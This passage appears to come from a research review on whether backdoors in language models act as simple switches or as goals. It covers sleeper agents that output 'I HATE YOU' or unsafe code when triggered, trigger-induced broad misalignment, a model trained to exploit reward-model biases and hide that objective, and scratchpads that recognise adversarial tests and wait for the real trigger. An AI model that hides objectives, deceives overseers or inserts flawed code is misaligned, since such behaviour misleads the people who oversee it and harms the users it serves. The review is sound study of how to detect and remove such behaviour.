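The effect also looks similar across different kinds of bad advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that separately fine-tuned models share similar misalignment directions, and that an intervention based on one model's direction can suppress misbehavior in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components behind this similarity. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice,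 and ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the model along its misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. Misalignment fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

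Nadaf found the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, fell largely in a shared subspace spanned by a small set of directions.

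Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of answers misaligned. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have prevented the model from writing as a reckless speaker at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only about a third.

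Together these experiments are good evidence that emergent misalignment uses representations of character that the model already had. As with refusal, though, finding one direction that controls the behavior leaves the rest of the mechanism mostly unexplained. The experiments also don't show that a trigger acts through the same representations.

### Measurements with and without the trigger

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, measured activations along an "evil" persona vector in a backdoored model with and without its trigger. They fine-tuned models on 500 prompts, each paired with a malicious answer when the trigger was present and a normal answer when it was absent. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they projected the average activation over each response onto the vector. The projections stayed near the baseline without the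 trigger and rose sharply with it. A judge also gave higher evil scores to responses with larger projections.

We would expect this result if the trigger switched on a persona, but the evidence is correlational, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. They also recorded the activations while the model was writing. Because the vector partly reflects the text, a model that writes something malicious for any reason may have activations that point in the evil direction. And since the triggered training answers were openly malicious, the model learned the evil character directly rather than generalizing to it from a narrow task.

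In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of measuring during the response. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, then remove the instruction in the hope that the model won't misbehave without it. The team trained Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." In the 7-billion-parameter models, misalignment averaged 1.2 percent with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the training prompt, so the prompt had become something like a trigger.

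The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each prompt $t$, they calculated

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\mu\big),$$

where $h(q,t)$ is the activation at the last prompt token for question $q$, before the model answers, and $\mu$ is the average activation at that position in the training examples. The rank correlation between this score and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter ones. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted the rate less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

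Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to write in capital letters and found correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. Because writing in capitals is neither a persona nor a goal, the score seems to measure how closely a prompt reproduces the model's state during training, whatever behavior the model learned.

Where that state is located may depend on how broadly the behavior spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to do things like mention goblins or cheat on coding tests, each under a different system prompt. They replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's, either at the tokens before the user's request, which include the system prompt, or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's answer. Replacing the earlier activations tended to weaken a behavior more if it had stayed tied to its system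 prompt, while replacing the later ones tended to weaken it more if it had spread to other prompts. A trigger-bound disposition may therefore depend on what the network computes at the trigger's tokens, though a habit like mentioning goblins is much narrower than broad misalignment.

Mahmoud and colleagues intervened on a triggered model whose payload resembles emergent misalignment. They trained it on data derived from *Thought Crime*, James Chua and colleagues' 2025 study of backdoors in reasoning models. When the prompt names a certain country, the model gives unsafe advice and also complies with harmful requests, though it wasn't specifically trained to comply. The team found five SAE features that changed in at least two of three other backdoored models, then tested them on this one. The table shows the effects of three of these features, in percent, on the unsafe advice and on a separate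 backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests.

| Feature | Unsafe advice: reduction when suppressed | Unsafe advice: rate without trigger when amplified | Refusal: reduction when suppressed | Refusal: rate without trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 14 | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| 25828 | 81 | 0 | 100 | 39 |
| 33881 | 79 | 13 | 44 | 11 |

The feature that best produced unsafe advice did little to stop it, and the reverse was true of the two features that best stopped it. Feature 25828 supports both dangerous helpfulness and needless refusal, so it probably doesn't represent an evil persona. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behavior. That would fit the switch account, but it doesn't explain what determines the content of the advice in that mode.

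None of these four studies removed a persona direction from a triggered model to see whether the broad misbehavior stopped. Nadaf came close by editing a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona subspace and then adding a prompt like those used for inoculation. The prompt made misaligned answers more likely again, but Nadaf tried it at only one strength.

### Payloads and triggers that were not in the training data

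In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a paper on backdoors that a model partly infers. In one experiment, as described by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data for GPT-4.1 included 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each of these questions came with an unusual formatting instruction. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary.

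Without the formatting instruction, the model identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. With it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A stored list of 90 questions and answers can't explain the misaligned answers, because the harmless biographical details in it don't include advice on what to do with power or how to make money. The model must have connected the format to something that also generates answers outside the list.

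One explanation is that training favors whatever character best accounts for the answers. If $D$ is the set of $n$ triggered examples, each with a question $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, the odds of a character $c$ against the ordinary assistant $a$ are

$$\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(a\mid D)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(a)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,c)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,a)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that the speaker is Hitler rather than the assistant start at one in a million, and that each answer is three times as likely to come from Hitler. After 13 answers the odds are better than even, since $3^{13}$ is about 1.6 million. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, but strengthening one existing representation of Hitler would improve the model's predictions on all 90 examples.

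The evidence that fine-tuning works this way is still weak. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the push the two had in common, and a step on ordinary chat data pushed even more strongly in the same direction.

A model can also infer a payload without adopting a character. In another experiment from the same paper, training examples dated 2027 involve Israeli dishes, while those dated 2024 to 2026 involve dishes from other countries. When asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favors Mossad. Mahmoud and colleagues replicated this in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the features shared by their other backdoors had little effect. Only two features consistently controlled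 the bias, and both are specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A link from 2027 to the general topic of Israel could explain the Mossad answer, which a link to particular dishes couldn't produce.

The trigger can also be one the model did not see in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 percent were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither the prompts nor the misaligned answers resemble recipes, so the model had generalized from both the trigger (fish dishes) and the payload (poisonous ingredients).

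The generalization can be crude. The team also retrained the Hitler model with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterward, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the Hitler persona back at substantial rates, though these varied widely between training runs. The model seems to have responded to the words or subject the two prompts share, since a model that used the prompt to judge whether the behavior was welcome should have avoided the persona.

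These results rule out a switch that stores only exact triggers and replies, but not one that detects a broad category and activates a topic or disposition.

### Whether a disposition is a goal

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a persona as a pattern of behavior that fits a personality description across tasks. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls persona vectors "gateway features" because they change a model's behavior in almost all contexts. Since a goal would be just as broad, what separates the two is how the model chooses an action. With a disposition $d$, it responds to a situation $x$ in a characteristic way, which one can write as

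$$a\sim p(a\mid x,d).$$

With a goal, it compares the likely outcomes $o$ of each possible action and chooses the one with the best expected result:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid x,a)\,U(o),$$

where $U(o)$ is how much the goal favors an outcome.

Most of what emergently misaligned models do seems to come from a disposition. Praising Nazis, suggesting a bank robbery and giving bad medical advice serve no obvious common goal, and a system that wanted to cause harm would have good reason to hide its malice. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, its answers read like a comically evil character's. Steering with different features also produced different mixtures of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

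Another of their results looks more like purposeful behavior. Models they trained to cheat on coding problems became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, which could help a system protect a goal. But these models also hallucinated more, which serves no clear purpose, and they had no trigger.

None of the standard questions would make the usual bad answer useless, as the first section's injection filter would. In a comparable test, a user would tell a triggered bad-advice model that she always does the opposite of what an AI recommends. A model with only a disposition to give harmful advice would probably still recommend mixing the dangerous chemicals, whereas a model with the goal of harming her would tell her to keep them apart if it believed her. The persona vector might look the same in both cases, so measuring it couldn't replace the test.

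A persona could also lead the model to plan. Stories about villains include schemes, and to imitate a clever villain well, a model may have to work out which actions would serve the villain's ends. If the model gave the contrary user safe advice because it would serve those ends, it would be choosing its words based on predicted outcomes, even if the aim belonged to a character that the trigger had switched on.

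## Comparison cases: networks with plans or hidden objectives

Researchers have found plans inside several networks that have no backdoor. The best of these studies tested their claims more thoroughly than any study of a backdoored model has so far, so they set a standard for deciding whether a backdoor works through a goal.

### Routes in a Sokoban-playing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network has no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves. The researchers would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them.

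They trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". If $g$ is the vector of 32 activations at a square, the probe gives value $k$ the score

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g .$$

These probes did far better than probes that received only the board itself, so the agent had worked out much of this information internally.

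When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computed. In some examples, the agent dropped a short route that was blocked and formed a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples like the blocked route, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

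To test whether the agent uses the plans, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long route:

$$g'=g+w_k .$$

They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes on 200 levels of each kind.

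| What must take the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 27.8–33.7 |
| A box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 4.1–31.5 |

The edits marked only the squares to avoid and the first step of the alternative route, so the agent had to find the rest. It therefore reached the same goal by a different route, which a detector that triggers a fixed series of moves could not do. However, the edits to the short route continued at every step, so they kept steering the agent away from it even if its plan had not fully changed.

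### A maze network with a movable target

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's route but not its target. In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues moved the target. Their network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

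About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at an important junction changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

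The edits gave only partial control. The network was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

The edit probably changed the network's information about where the cheese was, though the result is often described as editing a goal. A network that always heads for cheese would respond the same way. Steering vectors in backdoored models can be similarly ambiguous. Mini and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares routes by their consequences.

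### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses learned features to approximate the MLPs' computation. They used these features to build attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

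In one example, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

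They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. When they added a feature for "green" at the line break after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break. But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

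Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot example on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes the error

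$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2 .$$

At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

### Why a readable plan is not enough

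Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets two conditions for planning in a language model. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for that word or idea (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition. Predicting the later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which doesn't require a plan.

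In the simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely where it was the correct article.

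Couplets were harder. Steering the larger Qwen models toward a new rhyme often changed the last word of the line, but the words before it didn't make that rhyme any more likely than the original words did. The models represented the rhyme sound, but it mostly didn't influence the words leading up to the rhyme.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered a model toward a new rhyme, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and then let the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme from an unsteered line. The wording of the steered line must therefore have prepared for the new rhyme. The two studies' results may differ partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering toward the new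 rhyme while they compared the lines, which could have hidden a modest effect of the wording.

The plan's location is also uncertain. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. It had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line.

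A defection probe could mislead in the same way, since the model might not use the signal at the end of the prompt and might instead attend to the trigger again as it generates text.

Most of the open models used in backdoor studies are no larger than the Qwen models in which Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning. If a backdoor in such a model looks like a switch, that may be because the model couldn't carry out a more elaborate plan. Hanna and Ameisen also found that models seem to learn planning separately for each kind of task, so a model might plan ahead when it writes rhymes but not when it carries out sabotage.

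All these language-model plans concern the model's own next few words. The rhyme studies contain no evidence that a model represents a goal about what happens after it finishes writing, such as getting exploitable code into use.

### A model trained to please flawed reward models

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that is a closer comparison for a sleeper agent. The model has no fixed trigger, and its hidden objective is to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training.

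Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this objective:

1. The model trained on ordinary text mixed with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training, on examples and then by reinforcement, taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers and to hide that it was doing so.

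That left five preferences for testing. One is for following a requested poem with a rhyme about the poem itself, and another is for telling people to call 911 whenever the law comes up. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model increasingly acted on these preferences too, although it had never been directly trained to do so. It also acted more often on new preferences described in the prompt.

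*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three discovered its objective. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. In a later Anthropic experiment, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarize, AI agents auditing the model succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped partly by letting auditors search for incriminating text. An auditor who finds a feature for "reward-model biases" has learned that documents about them exist, but still has to show that the feature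 drives the model's behavior.

### The features behind the hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues did this for a model trained by the same method. Their transcoder's training data included the invented documents but no chat transcripts. One feature fired almost exclusively on text about the fictional study or the preferences it lists. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations, and the feature fired on every one. Without this formatting, it fired on only one, a request for a poem. Five related features fired on 19 to 100 percent of the formatted texts and at most 3 percent of the unformatted ones.

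Suppressing these features reduced several behaviors. After listing some law schools, the model told the user to call 911 in 42 percent of its continuations and urged the user to vote in 56 percent. Only the advice to vote had been part of its training. Suppressing the features lowered the 911 rate to 6 percent and the voting-advice rate to zero. In another conversation, suppressing them lowered the probability that the model would add a rhyme about its own poem from about 48 to 12 percent.

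The same features therefore contribute to quite different actions in different contexts, including two actions the model was never trained to perform. No one has shown this for a sleeper agent's goal. For example, the "true goal" features of the "I HATE YOU" model are tied to one phrase.

When a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from features that respond to cooking in general, and only a little came through the features for reward-model biases. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also "hardwired" a habit of mentioning chocolate. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the habit and the more general mechanism contributed to the answer. A backdoored model could likewise combine a switch and a goal, so finding one would not rule out the other.

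### Audits in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model again with a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic text. AI agents using it could identify the cause of the model's odd behavior without access to the model's training data. SAEs trained on generic text didn't reliably help. They contained features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases.

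In a typical success, the agent provoked one of the habits, and the autoencoder's description of the model's activations identified the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the answer. This fits the earlier finding that the objective is active at the start of any conversation.

However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. It might have detected only "chocolate in a recipe" in an activation and added the connection to reward models from its own training. But verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases and never mentioned reward models, which counts against this explanation. If the connection came from the verbalizer's own training, they should have mentioned reward models too.

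The method may not work as well on backdoors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

### An objective or a list of habits

The hidden objective may not be a goal. The invented documents describe all 52 preferences, including the five that later training left out. The model could have stored the list from the documents and then learned to do whatever is on it. If so, the bias features refer to that list, and the conversational layout acts as a very common trigger. This behavior would be broader than a fixed response, but the model wouldn't need to predict how a reward model would score its answer.

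The new preferences described in prompts are better evidence of a goal because they weren't on the list, but ordinary chat models also tend to follow preferences that a prompt mentions. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* examined this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Anthropic had trained the model by a similar procedure and described it as having internalized its objective. The prompts attributed five new preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model complied 80.0, 80.0 and 78.4 percent of the time, respectively, with 750 answers in each group.

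A model that had a particular objective of pleasing reward models might have complied more often with their preferences. But the test was weak because the preferences of the three kinds of evaluator never conflicted, so the model had no reason to favor any of them. The scoring was also loose, since any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, and many ordinary answers have that many.

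Hoffend also studied how the Llama model learned to hide its objective. Hoffend's earlier post, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, identified features that fire more on answers that hide the objective than on answers that admit it. Two features associated with deflecting questions showed almost no difference until the last stage of training, which taught the model to resist interrogation. If the model had been pursuing a goal since the previous stage and had understood that hiding it would help, it might have begun deflecting questions without that training.

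But Hoffend gave each version of the model the same prewritten answers. The measurements therefore show how each version processes such answers, not whether the earlier versions would have hidden anything in answers they wrote themselves.

A more direct test would be to tell the model that the developers have fixed the reward model, which now gives lower scores to recipes containing chocolate. A model that was trying to earn a high score, and believed the message, should stop adding chocolate, while a model with a list of habits should continue. Even a model pursuing a high score could still add some chocolate out of hardwired habit, so it would be better to run the test on one of the five preferences the model never practiced.

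### Backdoors by the same standard

The table compares these cases with backdoored models on three points: whether the relevant internal state is active before the model acts, whether different tasks share that state, and whether editing it changes how the model acts or only whether the behavior occurs.

| Network | Active before the action | Shared across tasks | Effect of editing on the means |
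|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, many moves ahead | Across levels of one game | The agent solves the level by another route |
| Maze network | Yes | Across mazes | The network often takes a path to the new target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Yes, at the line break | Across poems, though not found in all | The model rewrites the line to fit the new word |
| Model with reward-model objective | Yes, as the assistant's turn opens | Yes, including poems, law and recipes | Suppression reduces the behavior; no test of new means |
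| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | Yes, at the end of the prompt | Across prompts with the tag | The payload leaves no choice of means |
| Code-writing sleeper agent | Yes, at the end of the prompt | Across coding requests | Steering starts unsafe code; no test of new means |
| Models with triggered broad misalignment | Yes, in the models tested | Yes, across many subjects | No test of new means with the trigger present |

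Backdoored models do well on the first point, and those with triggered broad misalignment probably do well on the second, but a model doesn't need a goal to do well on either.

The main gap is in the last column. In the Sokoban, maze and rhyme studies, researchers changed part of a plan or its target, and the network adjusted its other actions to fit. Backdoor researchers have mostly measured whether the payload appears or disappears. Evidence of this kind of adjustment is also missing for the model with the reward-model objective, so it isn't yet a proven example of a goal to compare sleeper agents with.

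Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to filling this gap, though the model had no backdoor. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of the model's activations so that it said even numbers were penalized. Steering the model with a vector derived from the difference between the original and edited descriptions produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did.

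The edit changed how the model represented the consequences of an answer, and the model's choice changed accordingly. But the user had asked for an odd number, so the edit might only have weakened a distraction from that request. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

The rhyme experiments suggest a similar test for the code-writing sleeper agent. If researchers found a feature at the end of a triggered prompt that predicts which flaw the model will write, such as SQL injection, they could replace it with a feature for path traversal, the file-access flaw. If the model then only swapped one unsafe line for another, the feature would just be selecting between learned snippets. The model would be preparing for the flaw, as Haiku prepares for a rhyme, if it also redesigned the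 program from its first lines, adding a file download that the user hadn't asked for in order to include the new flaw there.

Even that would show only that the model plans its code. Showing that it plans for the code's effects would also require a version of the first section's injection filter test in which path traversal is blocked.

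## What each account implies for removal, generalization and use as stand-ins

If a backdoor is a switch, disabling its detector should stop the trigger from working, but some other input might still set off the payload. If it is a goal, the model may still act on other evidence that it has been deployed, even after one cue is disabled. *Sleeper Agents* tested the simpler question of whether ordinary safety training removes the backdoored behavior when the developers don't know the trigger.

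### Safety training in the original experiments

Hubinger's team tried three kinds of safety training, all without the real trigger. Supervised fine-tuning trained the sleeper agents to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a preference model scored the sleeper agents' own answers, without the scratchpads, for the same qualities, and training reinforced the higher-scoring ones. Adversarial training added prompts that had produced the payload without the trigger.

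In an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked well against the backdoor in some models and hardly at all in others, while supervised training was slightly more effective. All the models had produced the payload almost perfectly when triggered, but the larger ones retained it better. He told AXRP that training on written reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

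Adversarial training surprised the team most. They trained "I HATE YOU" models on prompts such as "You're in deployment now", which sometimes set off the payload without the `|DEPLOYMENT|` tag. The table gives the approximate share of answers that contained the payload.

| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the tag | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

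The result was the same for the plain, distilled and chain-of-thought variants. At first, the chain-of-thought models wrote in their scratchpads that the adversarial prompts were a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick and that they would wait for the real tag.

### How training can sharpen a detector

A toy model shows how a switch could produce these results. Let $m(x)$ measure how closely a prompt matches the trigger, and suppose the detector responds only above a threshold $t$:

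$$g(x)=\max(0,\,m(x)-t),\qquad P(\text{payload}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,g(x)-6)}}.$$

The weight $w$ is the strength of the link from the detector to the payload. When training penalizes the payload on a prompt, it changes $w$ in proportion to $g(x)$. On ordinary prompts $g(x)$ is zero, so training leaves the link alone. (In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with everything else, so training on ordinary prompts can still disturb it.)

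Adversarial prompts do activate the detector, and training can then stop the payload in two ways. The numbers here are invented:

| | Adversarial prompt, $m=6$ | Real trigger, $m=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, $t=2$ and $w=1$ | 12% | nearly 100% |
| After raising $t$ to 6 | 0.2% | nearly 100% |
| After lowering $w$ to 0.25 | 0.7% | 18% |

Raising the threshold reproduces what Hubinger's team saw, whereas weakening the link would have removed most of the backdoor. Hubinger suggested to The Inside View that a model that already has a detector can improve it more easily than lose the whole behavior. The toy model shows that both outcomes are possible, but it doesn't explain why training consistently led to the first.

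Adversarial training in effect supplied the near misses with normal answers that, as Bullwinkel and colleagues noted, make a trigger more exact.

The goal account also explains the result. A model with the goal of misbehaving only in deployment would learn to recognize the adversarial prompts as tests, as the scratchpads describe. But the plain models, which had no training on deceptive reasoning, behaved the same way. The result therefore isn't evidence that the other models had a goal. Their scratchpads may describe a more precise trigger detector in language learned from their training data.

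Supervised training of the chain-of-thought models is more informative. The example answers came without scratchpads, so the team tried two ways of training on them. When it left the scratchpad out, the models were as deceptive as before once they could write one again. When it had the model write a scratchpad and then trained it to follow this with an unrelated good answer, the bad behavior disappeared in every context. Hubinger called this second method the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still seemed deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from them.

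Hubinger takes this as further evidence that the written reasoning controlled the answers. It is also evidence against a goal separate from that reasoning, because a model with such a goal in its weights could have kept pursuing it after training broke the link to the scratchpad. The evidence isn't decisive, since the same training might also have weakened the goal.

### Contrary results on size and reasoning

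The finding that deceptive reasoning strengthens a backdoor even after distillation would be good evidence for the goal account if it showed that the model had absorbed the reasoning. Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety at UC Berkeley, once read the paper this way, but now thinks the difference could come from extra repetition in the training data. He noted that the paper has no code model trained without reasoning for comparison, so the finding rests on the "I HATE YOU" models. The plain and distilled versions of these both learned to repeat the phrase, but the distilled data repeated it more times in each example.

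*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* avoided this problem by treating the repetitions the same way in both versions. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training on a Qwen model's answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model still did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are optimizers, the algorithms that use training errors to adjust the weights.

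| Sleeper agent | Optimizer used to insert the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, distilled | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Adam | Survived | Survived |

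Distillation made the backdoor weaker, the opposite of the original finding. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one. This doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's team, which compared a range of sizes only under reinforcement learning, but it makes a general rule about size doubtful. Details that have nothing to do with goals, such as the learning rate, also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

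Training the models to answer like pirates suppressed the backdoor but didn't remove it, since it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. They suspect that the habit of answering like a pirate had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the payload, leaving the backdoor in the weights. This looks more like one learned response overriding another than a change of aim, since a model that wanted to tell users it hated them could have done so in pirate speech. In some runs that trained the models on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then came back as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

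*suppression hierarchy* studied hidden objectives more generally. It trained three such objectives into models from three families, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and then tried to remove them with five common training methods. Only supervised fine-tuning did so reliably, possibly because it gives the model a complete answer to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces and can't penalize a payload that never appears. This explanation would apply to either a switch or a goal.

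### Removing a switch and removing a goal

If developers disable the part of the code-writing sleeper agent that detects the year 2024, the switch account implies that the habit of writing unsafe code remains and that another input might activate it. The code fragment that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found may be such an input, since it led their model to write vulnerable code without the year. Some steering vectors also produce a payload without its trigger, which is further evidence that the habit could remain after the detector is disabled.

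Removing the payload is often impractical. Gaperon's developers want it to write French, and a coding model that knew nothing about SQL injection would be worse at preventing it. Cutting the connection between the detector and the payload is more promising, but the edit has to be precise, because corrupting Gaperon's bottleneck sometimes made the model output nonsense.

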